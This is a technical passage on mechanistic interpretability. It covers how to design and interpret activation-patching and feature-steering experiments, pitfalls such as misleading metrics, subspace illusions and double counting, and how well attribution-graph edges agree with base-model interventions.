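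Sufficiency in this sense therefore means only that the restored activation carries enough of the difference between the two prompts, provided the rest of the corrupted run can use it. In ordinary use, the neuron certainly can't produce "Prize" without the head. A test of necessity can err in the other direction, because a component the model uses can look unnecessary when a backup takes over. Which procedure finds more components depends on whether they work together like an AND gate or an OR gate.

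The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction, because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the prompts. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, and an Italian version of the same sentence to find where it represents the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would pick out the parts that select which fact to recall. The Louvre comparison would miss a component that recognizes a statement about a location, however important, because both prompts activate it equally. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploring and large ones for confirming a circuit.

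Researchers don't need to write a second prompt if they corrupt the original with random noise, as in *Layer-Order Inversion*, but the result depends heavily on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still give the right answer with only slightly less noise than the original experiments used.

For the acronym prompt, a natural partner prompt is "The National Regional Analytics Group (N", which should give "RAG" instead of "DAG". The three "Digital" features are probably inactive on "Regional", so patching in their values from the partner run would be the same as setting them to zero. To make the model produce the R, the experimenter would also have to turn on the features that were active on "Regional". Zeroing tests whether the "Digital" features are necessary for the D, while swapping both sets of features tests whether the word's features determine the letter.

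### Which number to read off

The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, for example "Mary" minus "John". It is useful because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference also roughly add up. It is also unaffected by anything that raises both scores by the same amount, such as a component that only indicates that a name should come next.

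Probability is easier to explain to an outsider than the logit difference, but harder to interpret. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and a component adds 2 to the logit difference. The probability of the right token rises from 50% to 88% if the model was undecided, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if the difference was already 4, even though the component did the same thing in both cases. Log-probability has a similar problem near certainty. Accuracy and rank are even worse for exploratory work, because they change only when a threshold is crossed, and the whole change is then attributed to whichever component happened to cross it.

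The choice of measure can change which layer looks decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, while its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly.

The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose a clean run gives the right name a probability of 90% and the wrong name 2%, and a corrupted run swaps these figures. If a denoising patch damages the model so badly that both names end up at 0.1%, the logit difference is zero, halfway between its values in the two runs. The patch then appears to restore half of the clean behavior, although it has made the right name less likely than it was in the corrupted run.

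| Measure (made-up figures) | Corrupted run | After the damaging patch |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −3.8 | 0 |
| Probability of the right name | 2% | 0.1% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 3.35 | 5.98 |

The patch has made the right answer twenty times less likely, yet by logit difference it has restored half of the behaviour, since the clean run's difference is +3.8. (The KL figures assume that all other tokens keep their relative proportions.) This false positive is a particular risk in denoising, because the corrupted run favours the wrong answer and almost any damage will reduce that preference.

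KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the clean run's, so it registers general damage but also changes that have nothing to do with the question. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, offer a useful compromise. They list the possible answers in advance and report both the total probability of the listed answers and how that total is divided among them. In the example, the right name's share of the total rises while the total itself falls from 92% to 0.2%, which shows the damage clearly.

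None of these measures is enough to support a claim about a pathway, which also requires measuring the intermediate component's activation. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. That seems reasonable as long as the experimenter also checks the probability of each of the two answers.

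### The subspace patching illusion

Even a carefully measured effect may come from a process that the model never uses on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for patches that replace only an activation's component along one direction v. If the activations on the source and target prompts have components p_A and p_B along v, the patch adds (p_A − p_B)v to the target's activation.

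Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it never varies but would affect the output if it did.

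Suppose the network is running on x = 1, with hidden units (1, 0, 1), and the experimenter patches from a run on x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The patch adds 2 to each of them, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output matches an input of 5, although the third unit, which carries the signal, still holds a 1. This happens because the difference between the two runs in the disconnected first unit determines how much the patch adds to the dormant second unit.

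In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in an IOI sentence. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They searched once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream just after it. The illusion is likely in MLP layers, because at least 2,304 of this layer's 3,072 hidden dimensions have no effect on its output.

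| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction inside the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

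For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that three attention heads central to the task do not read. Patching the whole MLP activation inserts a state that the layer actually produces, but has no useful effect. The MLP direction works only when it takes its signal from dimensions that cannot affect the output. The residual-stream direction passes both checks.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that good directions fail the test. In the copying network, the third unit is the correct direction, but removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction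 loses 80% of its effect.

This counterexample is weaker than it looks because it depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. When the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is exactly 5. This makes the loss smaller, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would increase it. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one hidden direction that matters, and every other direction reduces to it once the disconnected part is removed. So the copying network can illustrate the problem but can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, which is a better guide, the test clearly separated the two directions.

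Wu and colleagues' objection to the measure has more force. They take 4.2% of answers flipping as a failure to find anything, whereas Makelov and colleagues think a 46.7% fall in the logit difference is significant for one component among several. Wu and colleagues point out that a move from a probability of 0.505 to 0.5025 is also a fall of about 50%, though the behaviour hardly changes. That is a fair warning about small logit differences, but the average on this task was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A fall of nearly half leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, which is a large loss of confidence even though few answers change. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only one would be misleading.

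They also criticize a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may encode only "give the other answer". For the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues did test on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 70% of answers right when they searched the residual stream, but 4% when they searched the MLP layer. In 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues presented the case as an example of a successful edit that fails to identify the natural mechanism. A transcoder feature writes directly to the MLP layer's output, so it avoids the disconnected dimensions inside the layer, but later layers may still contain dormant pathways.

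### Activations that the model never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, asked how often interventions push a model into states it never reaches by itself. Geometry alone makes this likely. If a class of natural activations fills a disc of radius r, a patch that takes the first coordinate from one point on the rim and the second from another can land r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also measured divergence in practice for three common methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoders (networks that reconstruct activations from features), and found that all three shifted activations away from the natural distribution by more than its ordinary variation.

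Divergence from natural activations is sometimes harmless. If no later computation responds to a change, the change cannot affect a claim about the output. Divergence is worrying when it triggers a hidden pathway, a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs and becomes active only under the intervention.

One constructed example is a network with four inputs and three ReLU units, where a positive total means class A. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and each activates one of the first two units. The natural B states activate none. To turn a B into an A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the total rises to 0.5, which means class A. However, the first two units, which natural A states use, are still off. The whole effect comes from the third unit, which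 no natural state activates.

The same network also shows why an average can be a poor replacement value. The mean of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its total is zero, so it is not an A state.

Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context signal and a third class, C. When the signal is weak, the patched state gives the expected answer, A. When it is 0.8, the patched state gives C, although a signal of that strength would never produce C without the patch. An edit can therefore pass every test on one set of prompts and still fail on another.

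As a partial remedy, they train the direction with an extra penalty that pulls patched activations towards the average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a light penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In a small synthetic task, directions with less divergence also transferred better to classes left out of training. They have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless, and they warn that less divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. They advise reporting how far the intervention moved the activations and repeating it in different contexts.

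### Whether the edit changed the intended property, and only that

When an edit targets a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, rather than a particular component, it may leave traces of the old value or disturb other properties. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both faults in BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. They used sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys".

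They edited the representation of the subject's grammatical number, then used separately trained classifiers, called validation probes, to read the grammatical number of both nouns from the result. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's reading of the target property and the intended reading. (It is unrelated to the completeness of a graph or a circuit.) Selectivity is 1 minus the suitably scaled change in the reading of the property that should have stayed the same. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S). An edit with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. Making no edit gives perfect selectivity but a reliability of 0.

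Every method tested traded one quality against the other, and none was reliable in all layers. Nonlinear edits did better in early and middle layers, while linear edits did better in late layers. Edits that set the property to its opposite value were far more reliable than edits meant to erase it, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's behaviour. This is consistent with preferring patching to ablation, though the evidence comes from an old model and two binary properties. The probes also measure only what a classifier can read from the activations, which may differ from what later layers use.

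### Writing the prediction down

Muratore and Mathis have the investigator declare, before any training, which answers a variable can produce and which of them each intervention should yield. A test of an attribution graph needs the same discipline, plus a size. For the acronym case, suppose the graph credits the "Digital" supernode with 60% of the preactivation of the features for saying D, and with almost nothing for the features that handle the third word's initial. With these invented figures, the experimenter might write:

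- Target: the three "Digital" features, set to zero at that token in the 18-layer model, with the reconstruction error left in place.
- Prompts: 30 invented organisation names with "Digital" as the second word and varied words after it, all of which the model completes correctly.
- Direction and size: the preactivation of the features for saying D falls by 45–75% on average. The features for the third word's initial change by less than 10%. The logit difference between the right acronym and the same acronym with R in place of D falls on at least 27 prompts.
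- Refuting result: the features for saying D fall by less than 20%, or the features for the third word's initial fall by as much as they do.

The second refuting result would suggest that the edit had damaged the model's general ability to write acronyms. A fall of between 20% and 45% would be consistent with the pathway existing but would count against the graph's estimate of its strength.

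## Testing a graph's edges in the base model

Experimenters usually test one path through an attribution graph at a time. In the acronym graph, one such path starts at the "Digital" supernode (A), passes through the features for saying D (B) and those for saying "DA" (C), and ends at the token "DAG". Suppose that A reads the residual stream at layer 3, B at layer 6 and C at layer 10 (invented numbers). The experiment has six steps:

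1. Run the base model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and logits. Apply the CLT's encoder to the residual stream to get the normal activations of A, B and C.
2. Choose a steering factor M, the number that will multiply A's activation. The graph predicts that B's preactivation will change by (M − 1) times the edge from A to B.
3. Write A's altered output into the base model's MLP outputs and let the later layers run.
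4. Apply the encoder to the altered stream to measure B, C and a few features that the graph does not connect to A. Record the new logits.
5. Repeat the run while holding B at its normal activation. If C and the answer return to normal, A was acting on them through B.
6. Change B alone and check that C and the answer follow.

Step 5 distinguishes a claim about a pathway from two separate claims about effects. Step 3 needs the most care because a CLT feature writes to many layers.

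### How a feature's effect gets counted twice

To strengthen a CLT feature, one can add its decoder vector at every layer it writes to while the model runs, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can count the effect twice.

Suppose a feature's decoder writes +1 to the MLP output at layer 2 and +1 at layer 3, for a total of 2. The CLT learned these writes by imitating the base model, where layer 3 may produce its +1 because it reads the +1 from layer 2. If so, adding +1 at layer 2 already causes layer 3 to produce +1, and injecting another +1 at layer 3 gives a total of 3 instead of the intended 2.

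| What the experimenter does | Change at layer 2 | Change at layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds +1 at both layers | +1 | +1 injected, +1 in response | 3 |
| Fixes both outputs at normal plus 1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Adds +1 at layer 2 only | +1 | Whatever layer 3 does in response | 2 if it responds as supposed, 1 if it doesn't respond |

The excess can grow quickly when a feature writes to many layers. Per-layer transcoders largely avoid this problem because each of their features writes to one layer.

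### Constrained and iterative patching

Constrained patching is the method in the middle row of the table. The experimenter chooses a range of layers, takes their MLP outputs from the unperturbed run, and replaces A's contribution to each output with M times that contribution. The model then runs with those outputs fixed, and only the layers after the range compute freely. Nothing inside the range can respond to the change, so there is no double counting. However, the choice of the last layer in the range determines what the experiment can detect:

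- With a range of layers 3 to 5, the edit includes everything A writes before B reads. B is almost certain to change. Layers 6 to 9 run freely, so apart from A's direct effect on C, C changes only if the base model passes B's change on.
- With a range of layers 3 to 9, B still changes but has no influence on C, because the experimenter has fixed the outputs B would have altered. C shows only A's direct effect.
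- With layer 3 alone, layers 4 and 5 have to produce the rest of A's supposed output themselves. If B changes by less than predicted, the CLT may have credited A with something those layers compute from other parts of the stream.

Iterative patching lets a change to A affect other features inside the range. After changing A, the experimenter recomputes the stream at the next layer, applies the encoder to get new feature activations, decodes them, and repeats these steps to the end of the range. The base model then runs its remaining layers from the resulting state. This captures a change in B and its effect on C even if B and C are both inside the range.

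The drawback of iterative patching is that the CLT produces the responses within the range. If the graph shows B exciting C, the CLT will usually reproduce that effect, because the graph was built from it. Errors also accumulate with each round of encoding and decoding, and the result can include knock-on effects that the base model doesn't have. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider iterative patching less suitable than constrained patching for validating a graph, although it accounts for more of a feature's effects, including real knock-on effects that constrained patching can miss.

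### Why direct edges almost always pass

If an experimenter suppresses A with constrained patching, keeps the attention patterns frozen, and finds that B falls as the graph predicted, this is very weak evidence about the base model. When the patching range extends to the layer where B reads, the experiment multiplies the same numbers that gave the edge its weight, so B's preactivation has to change by (M − 1) times that weight, apart from small differences in normalization.

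Ameisen and colleagues therefore say that direct edges are almost guaranteed to be confirmed under these conditions. Even a badly trained transcoder would pass, which is a reason to be cautious about aggregate agreement figures that include direct edges.

The real test is whether the fall in B also lowers C and the answer. The base model's own MLP layers have to produce that effect, and nothing in the CLT's weights guarantees that they will.

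### The acronym, Michael Jordan and 36+59

In their acronym experiments on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each supernode's activation by −1 and measured the other supernodes' activations as a fraction of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a word reduced the features for saying its initial, but for the most part this result is nearly automatic. The features for saying "DA" are more informative because they lie a step further along in the graph. Their activation fell when the researchers suppressed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", which fits the graph, though direct edges may account for part of the fall.

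Suppressing other features on the path, those for an A in the second position or those for saying "DA", had only a minor effect on the score of "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues explain this partly by group size, since the group for the second-position A has one feature and the group for the initial D has six. The second-position A group also acts on the answer indirectly, through the "DA" features. Suppressing it did have an effect when they used a stronger steering factor of −5.

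The Michael Jordan experiments described earlier support two parallel routes to "basketball". The graph also contains a supernode of features for discussing basketball, which lies between the name and the answer. Suppressing this supernode greatly lowered the score of "basketball". So both the name and the supernode affect the answer, but this doesn't show how much of the name's effect passes through the supernode. The graph also has a direct edge from the "Michael Jordan" features to the answer, and step 5 would measure how much of the effect takes each path.

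We can draw more specific predictions from the addition case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and the resulting graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which feeds features for a sum ending in 5.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the lookup step. Before thresholding, a feature that reads both numbers directly has an input h that is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Therefore

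h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If a feature is computed in one step from the two numbers and is active for 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. So no such feature can detect a given sum. The path therefore needs an intermediate stage, and any effect of "ends in 6" on the sum features through that stage is a knock-on effect.

The researchers multiplied each group by −1:

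| Suppressed group | What fell | What stayed mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" or "ends in 9" | The 6-and-9 lookup features, and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95 | The size path, including features for a sum near 92 |
| "About 30" or "about 59" | The rough-size lookup features and the features for the sum's size | The last-digit path |

Each path could fail while the other kept working, which is good evidence that they are separate. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. With "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91. Both answers have the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit, as expected from the graph.

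The specific wrong digits are harder to explain. An answer of 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such patterns. The reversal may be part of the explanation, because multiplying "ends in 6" by −1 inserts an opposite signal that no ordinary sum produces.

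Other interventions suppressed later steps. Reversing the 6-and-9 lookup features spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and reversing the features for a sum ending in 95 spread them more widely.

### Reversal, large factors and the choice of layer

An edge weight in the graph is a prediction about the effect of removing a feature, which means setting its steering factor to 0. Ameisen and colleagues often went beyond removal because removing a feature changed the output too little. They suspect that their edits capture only part of each mechanism and that exaggerating an edit makes up for the missing part. That may be true, but exaggeration also makes a weak edge look strong.

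Suppose B has a preactivation of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, and A supplies 0.15 of the 0.9.

| Steering factor for A | Predicted change in B's preactivation | New preactivation | Is B still active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.75 | Yes |
| −1 | −0.30 | 0.60 | Yes |
| −5 | −0.90 | 0 | No |

A supplies only a sixth of B's input, yet multiplying A's activation by −5 turns B off completely. An effect at −5 shows that A *can* influence B, but not that A matters much to B when the model runs normally. The evidence for the second-position A in the acronym case has this weakness. Its small effect at −1 is a better estimate of its importance than the result at −5.

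Reversal also creates a state that the CLT never produces, since its features cannot be negative. The hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues described are therefore a greater risk at −1 than at 0, and greater still at −5. Amplification has the same problem. In a demonstration of *circuit-tracer* on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Hanna and colleagues used a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value (presumably their value on a matching prompt about Oakland, since ten times an inactive feature is still zero). The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. This is convincing evidence that the two groups of features carry information about the state, but we can learn little from it about the size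 of any edge.

Nor do larger factors always have larger effects. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied systems in which a language model extracts facts from conversations, stores them and retrieves them later. They scaled the features they had linked to extracting and using facts, then measured the proportion of facts recalled:

| Steering factor | Recall with Qwen-3 4B | Recall with Qwen-3 8B |
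|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 79.4% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 74.4% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 91.8% |

In the 4B model, amplifying by a factor of 5 almost destroys recall while a factor of 10 slightly improves it, so anyone who tried only one would reach the wrong conclusion about the other. The 8B results are much easier to interpret, because removal greatly harms recall and amplification slightly improves it at every factor.

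Choosing the layer gives the experimenter another chance to find an effect. For each supernode in the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues tried different last layers and used the one that suppressed the answer most. If an edit had no real effect, and its measured results at 15 different last layers were independent and scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would average about 1.7. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the bias is probably smaller, but it always favours the hypothesis. Controls such as random features need the same search over layers for the comparison to be fair.

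A sweep over layers is more useful when the graph predicts its shape, because a curve of the right shape is harder to get by accident than one large value. The "Analytics" features affect "DAG" mainly through features at layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended further, because the fixed outputs would block the knock-on effects. They published the whole sweep for each "Analytics" feature, though with a large steering factor.

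It seems best to start every test with a factor of 0 and a last layer chosen from the graph. If that has no visible effect, larger factors are worth trying, as long as the experimenter reports all of them and treats the result as exploratory. Ameisen and colleagues call their own tests very coarse because they usually changed several features at once, checked only the direction of the effects and picked the most favourable layer.

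### With attention frozen and unfrozen

Experimenters should run each test twice, once with attention patterns frozen at their normal values and once with the model recomputing them. The frozen run is the fairer test of the graph, which assumes fixed attention. The unfrozen run shows how the edit affects the model in normal use.

If the two runs agree, changes in attention don't cause the effect. If the effect appears only in the frozen run, changes in attention offset it when the model runs normally. If it appears only in the unfrozen run, the feature probably acts by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. The word "National" in the acronym prompt is a likely example of this last case. If Ameisen and colleagues are right about how it acts, suppressing its features should have little effect in the frozen run and more in the unfrozen one.

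Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, left attention unfrozen for this reason. They argue that a positive result is then stronger evidence, since freezing no longer forces some of the direct effects. They automatically grouped features of Gemma-2-2B by how the features responded to a few related prompts. Then they suppressed the groups for one US state, its capital and a city in it, and amplified the corresponding groups for another state. The model switched to the intended capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. The same method worked for 77.8% of pairs in a task about books and their authors, but only 18.9% in one about painters.

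The switches are impressive, but they don't test the graph's edges. Birardi and Paulo added scaled decoder vectors at all the downstream layers, which risks the double counting described above. Their default amplification factor was 20, and when that failed, they searched for a factor that worked. They also counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups produced the switch. Randomly chosen features rarely succeeded even with a similar search, so the groups carry the right information. It is still unknown whether the groups act along the paths in the graph, and how strongly.

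### Checking what a library runs

Some papers report interventions "on the replacement model", but often the phrase only reflects the name of an object in the code. If it were literally true, the test would never have involved the base model, and its agreement with the graph would be very weak evidence.

In *circuit-tracer*, a `ReplacementModel` holds a language model together with its transcoders. By default it is a subclass of `HookedTransformer`, the TransformerLens class for reading and editing a language model's activations, so it can run the base model with a few activations changed. An intervention is a list of entries such as (8, 3, 3829, 5.0), which sets feature 3829 at layer 8 and token position 3 to 5.0. The last number is the new activation, not a multiplier, so reversing a feature with an activation of 2.5 means entering −2.5.

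Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in *circuit-tracer*, with constrained patching as an option. They also offer direct-effects patching, which blocks indirect effects. Readers can't tell which of these methods a paper used if it names only *circuit-tracer*.

The agent-memory study has this ambiguity. In one appendix, Mao and colleagues write that they intervened on the replacement model with attention frozen. In another, they write that they decode the difference between the edited and normal feature activations and add it to the MLP's output during the forward pass. This is the error-preserving edit described earlier, which leaves the real MLP output in place. If the code does what the second appendix describes, they ran the experiment on the base model.

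However, their fidelity figures are puzzling. They report that the replacement model matched the original's most likely token on at least 97% of prompts, with a KL divergence below 0.003. Even the fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders discussed earlier had a KL divergence of 0.20. The memory prompts are more predictable than ordinary text, which should help. But a divergence this close to zero suggests the model they measured may have kept the real MLP outputs or the error terms, in which case the figure is weak evidence of the transcoders' quality.

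Anyone with access to the code can settle such questions in three steps:

1. Run the library's model with no edits and compare its logits with those of the base model, loaded separately. A difference larger than rounding error means that something has replaced part of the base model. A match is not enough, because a local replacement model also matches.
2. Change one feature through the library, then make the same change by hand in the separate base model. For a per-layer transcoder, this means adding (new activation − old activation) times the decoder vector to the MLP output at that layer. Use the same attention setting and fix the same layers. If the logits agree, the base model's own layers produced the effect.
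3. Write down the patching method, the range of layers, the attention setting and the version of the library.

The project's PyPI page lists a different code repository from the one in the paper by Hanna and colleagues, so the installed version's defaults may not be the published ones.

### A planning study with conditions stated in advance

In the experiments on acronyms and addition, it is not always clear what result would have counted against the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests whether language models plan ahead without writing the plan down, and it is stricter because it sets two conditions before describing its experiments. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that allow it to follow (backward planning).

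The second condition excludes cases that would otherwise look like planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" two words later. But the model could predict the next word, "is", without that representation, so this wouldn't count as planning.

The main test uses sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant", so it has to choose "an" over "a" before it reaches the noun. Of the Qwen-3 models studied with transcoders, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Its graph showed a path from features for "accountant" through features for saying "a" or "an" to the answer.

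The researchers counted any feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or the start of it) or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They set these features to zero where a model had produced the right article and multiplied them by 5 where it had not.

Removing the features made "an" less likely. Amplifying them made it much more likely, while amplifying random features did not. Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the planned noun mainly to override it. The evidence for planning therefore comes almost entirely from the "an" sentences.

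A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" features promote the token "an" directly. To test this, the researchers repeated both edits while freezing all other features, so that only direct effects remained. Removal then did less harm, and amplification hurt as often as it helped. Most of the useful effect must therefore pass through other features, an indirect effect of the kind the graph predicted. Freezing every other feature at once doesn't show which of them matter. Showing that the "a" or "an" features carry the effect would require freezing only those.

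The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case choosing "an" would not be planning. The paper addresses this with a second task, where the model must choose "is" or "are" before giving a number, as in "there is 1 dog left". The paper found planning there too, and "is 1 dog" is much less plausible as a single unit.

Rhyming couplets mostly failed the same conditions. The larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time, and their graphs contained features for the rhyming sound. But even in these models, the rhyme word did not influence the words leading up to it. A looser definition that counted any early trace of a future word as a plan would probably have counted the couplets as planned too.

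## How often graph edges and base-model interventions agree

The experiments described so far tested paths that researchers had picked because they looked interesting, so they are a poor guide to how far one can trust an untested edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ablated features in bulk on a sample of prompts and compared the effects with the graphs' numbers. The graphs ranked the effects fairly well, but the replacement model was much worse at predicting the effects of a change many layers later. The published figures don't show what share of edges have the right sign and roughly the right size.

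### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

In one test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the underlying model on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the ablation. They used constrained patching and tried several ranges of layers. The feature's influence score, which counts paths of every length, predicted the divergence best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation.

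Influence's advantage over the direct edge matters because direct effects are nearly guaranteed to agree with the graph when attention is frozen. The extra accuracy probably comes from multi-step paths, so those paths seem to carry some information about the base model. The result also gives some support to pruning graphs by influence. But the correlation is between the logarithms of the two quantities, so a graph that overestimated every effect tenfold would score just as well. KL divergence also has no sign, so a feature that raises the answer's probability and one that lowers it can look the same.

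They then measured how features affect one another. They again ablated every feature, this time fixing the MLP outputs from the layer where the feature reads to two layers later, a choice they call arbitrary. They recorded how much each downstream feature's activation changed as a fraction of its normal value. Averaged over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between graph influence and the size of this change was 0.72. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect.

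Some of this agreement follows from how the edit works. If a feature reads at layer 3, the edit fixes the MLP outputs of layers 3 to 5, so a target at layer 6 or earlier can change only through a direct edge. More distant targets are a real test, but it is unfairly hard in one respect, because the edit leaves out whatever the feature is supposed to write at layer 6 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues average over all pairs and don't break the result down by distance, so we can't tell how much of the 0.72 comes from nearby pairs. They also don't compare it with the result for a simpler predictor, such as the source feature's activation, although they did so for effects on the output.

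### What a rank correlation leaves untested

The influence score has no sign, so the researchers took the absolute value of each measured change before ranking it. In a made-up example of what this can hide, feature A has edges to five other features, and the experimenter removes A.

| Target | Change the graph predicts | Change in the base model | Rank by size in the graph | Rank by size in the base model |
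|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −50% | −20% | 1 | 1 |
| C | −30% | −10% | 2 | 2 |
| D | +20% | −8% | 3 | 3 |
| E | −10% | −3% | 4 | 4 |
| F | −5% | −1% | 5 | 5 |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here every d is zero, so ρ is exactly 1. Yet the graph is wrong about D. It shows A inhibiting D, so removing A should make D more active, but D becomes less active. An experimenter who wanted to strengthen D and relied on this graph would suppress A and get the opposite result. The graph also overestimates every effect, by a factor of between 2.5 and 5.

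Keeping the signs would expose the first error. In a ranking from the most negative change to the most positive, D comes last in the graph but third in the base model, and E and F each move by one place. The squared rank differences add up to 6, and ρ falls to 0.7. The sizes of the changes would still go unchecked, since no ranking depends on them.

With a correlation of about 0.7, the graph can also misrank many individual edges. With five edges, ρ is 0.7 if the strongest edge in the graph is only the third strongest in the base model and the next two each move up a place. The square of 0.72 is 0.52, so the graph's ranking accounts for only about half the variation in the measured ranking. A correlation of this size is useful for choosing which of several hundred features to test first, but it isn't enough to support a claim that one particular feature acts on another.

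The 0.72 compares influence along all paths with the total effect of an ablation, so it isn't a score for edges. If the graph had the wrong intermediate steps between A and C but roughly the right total, the pair would still count as a success.

### Making the same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model with the underlying model as a whole. They froze attention in both models and made the same change at one token position in each. At each later layer, they subtracted the normal activations from the changed ones to get each model's response as a vector, then measured how similar the two vectors were.

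They tried three kinds of change: adding a random direction to the residual stream, adding the direction that a feature's encoder reads, and altering a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the third the most natural. The model may hardly respond to a random direction, while the replacement model is most sensitive to the encoder directions.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity of the two responses was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. A cosine of 1 means that the responses point in the same direction and a cosine of 0 that they have nothing in common. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is what one would get by predicting no response at all. If the predicted response is k times as long as the real one and the cosine between them is c, then

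error = 1 + k² − 2kc

With c = 0.8 and k = 1, the error is 0.4. The two averages are therefore consistent with a prediction that is about the right size but points in a somewhat wrong direction, although k = 0.6 would give the same error. The 0.8 may be a little high. For the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, the cosine in the next layer was between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on where and how the researchers made the change.

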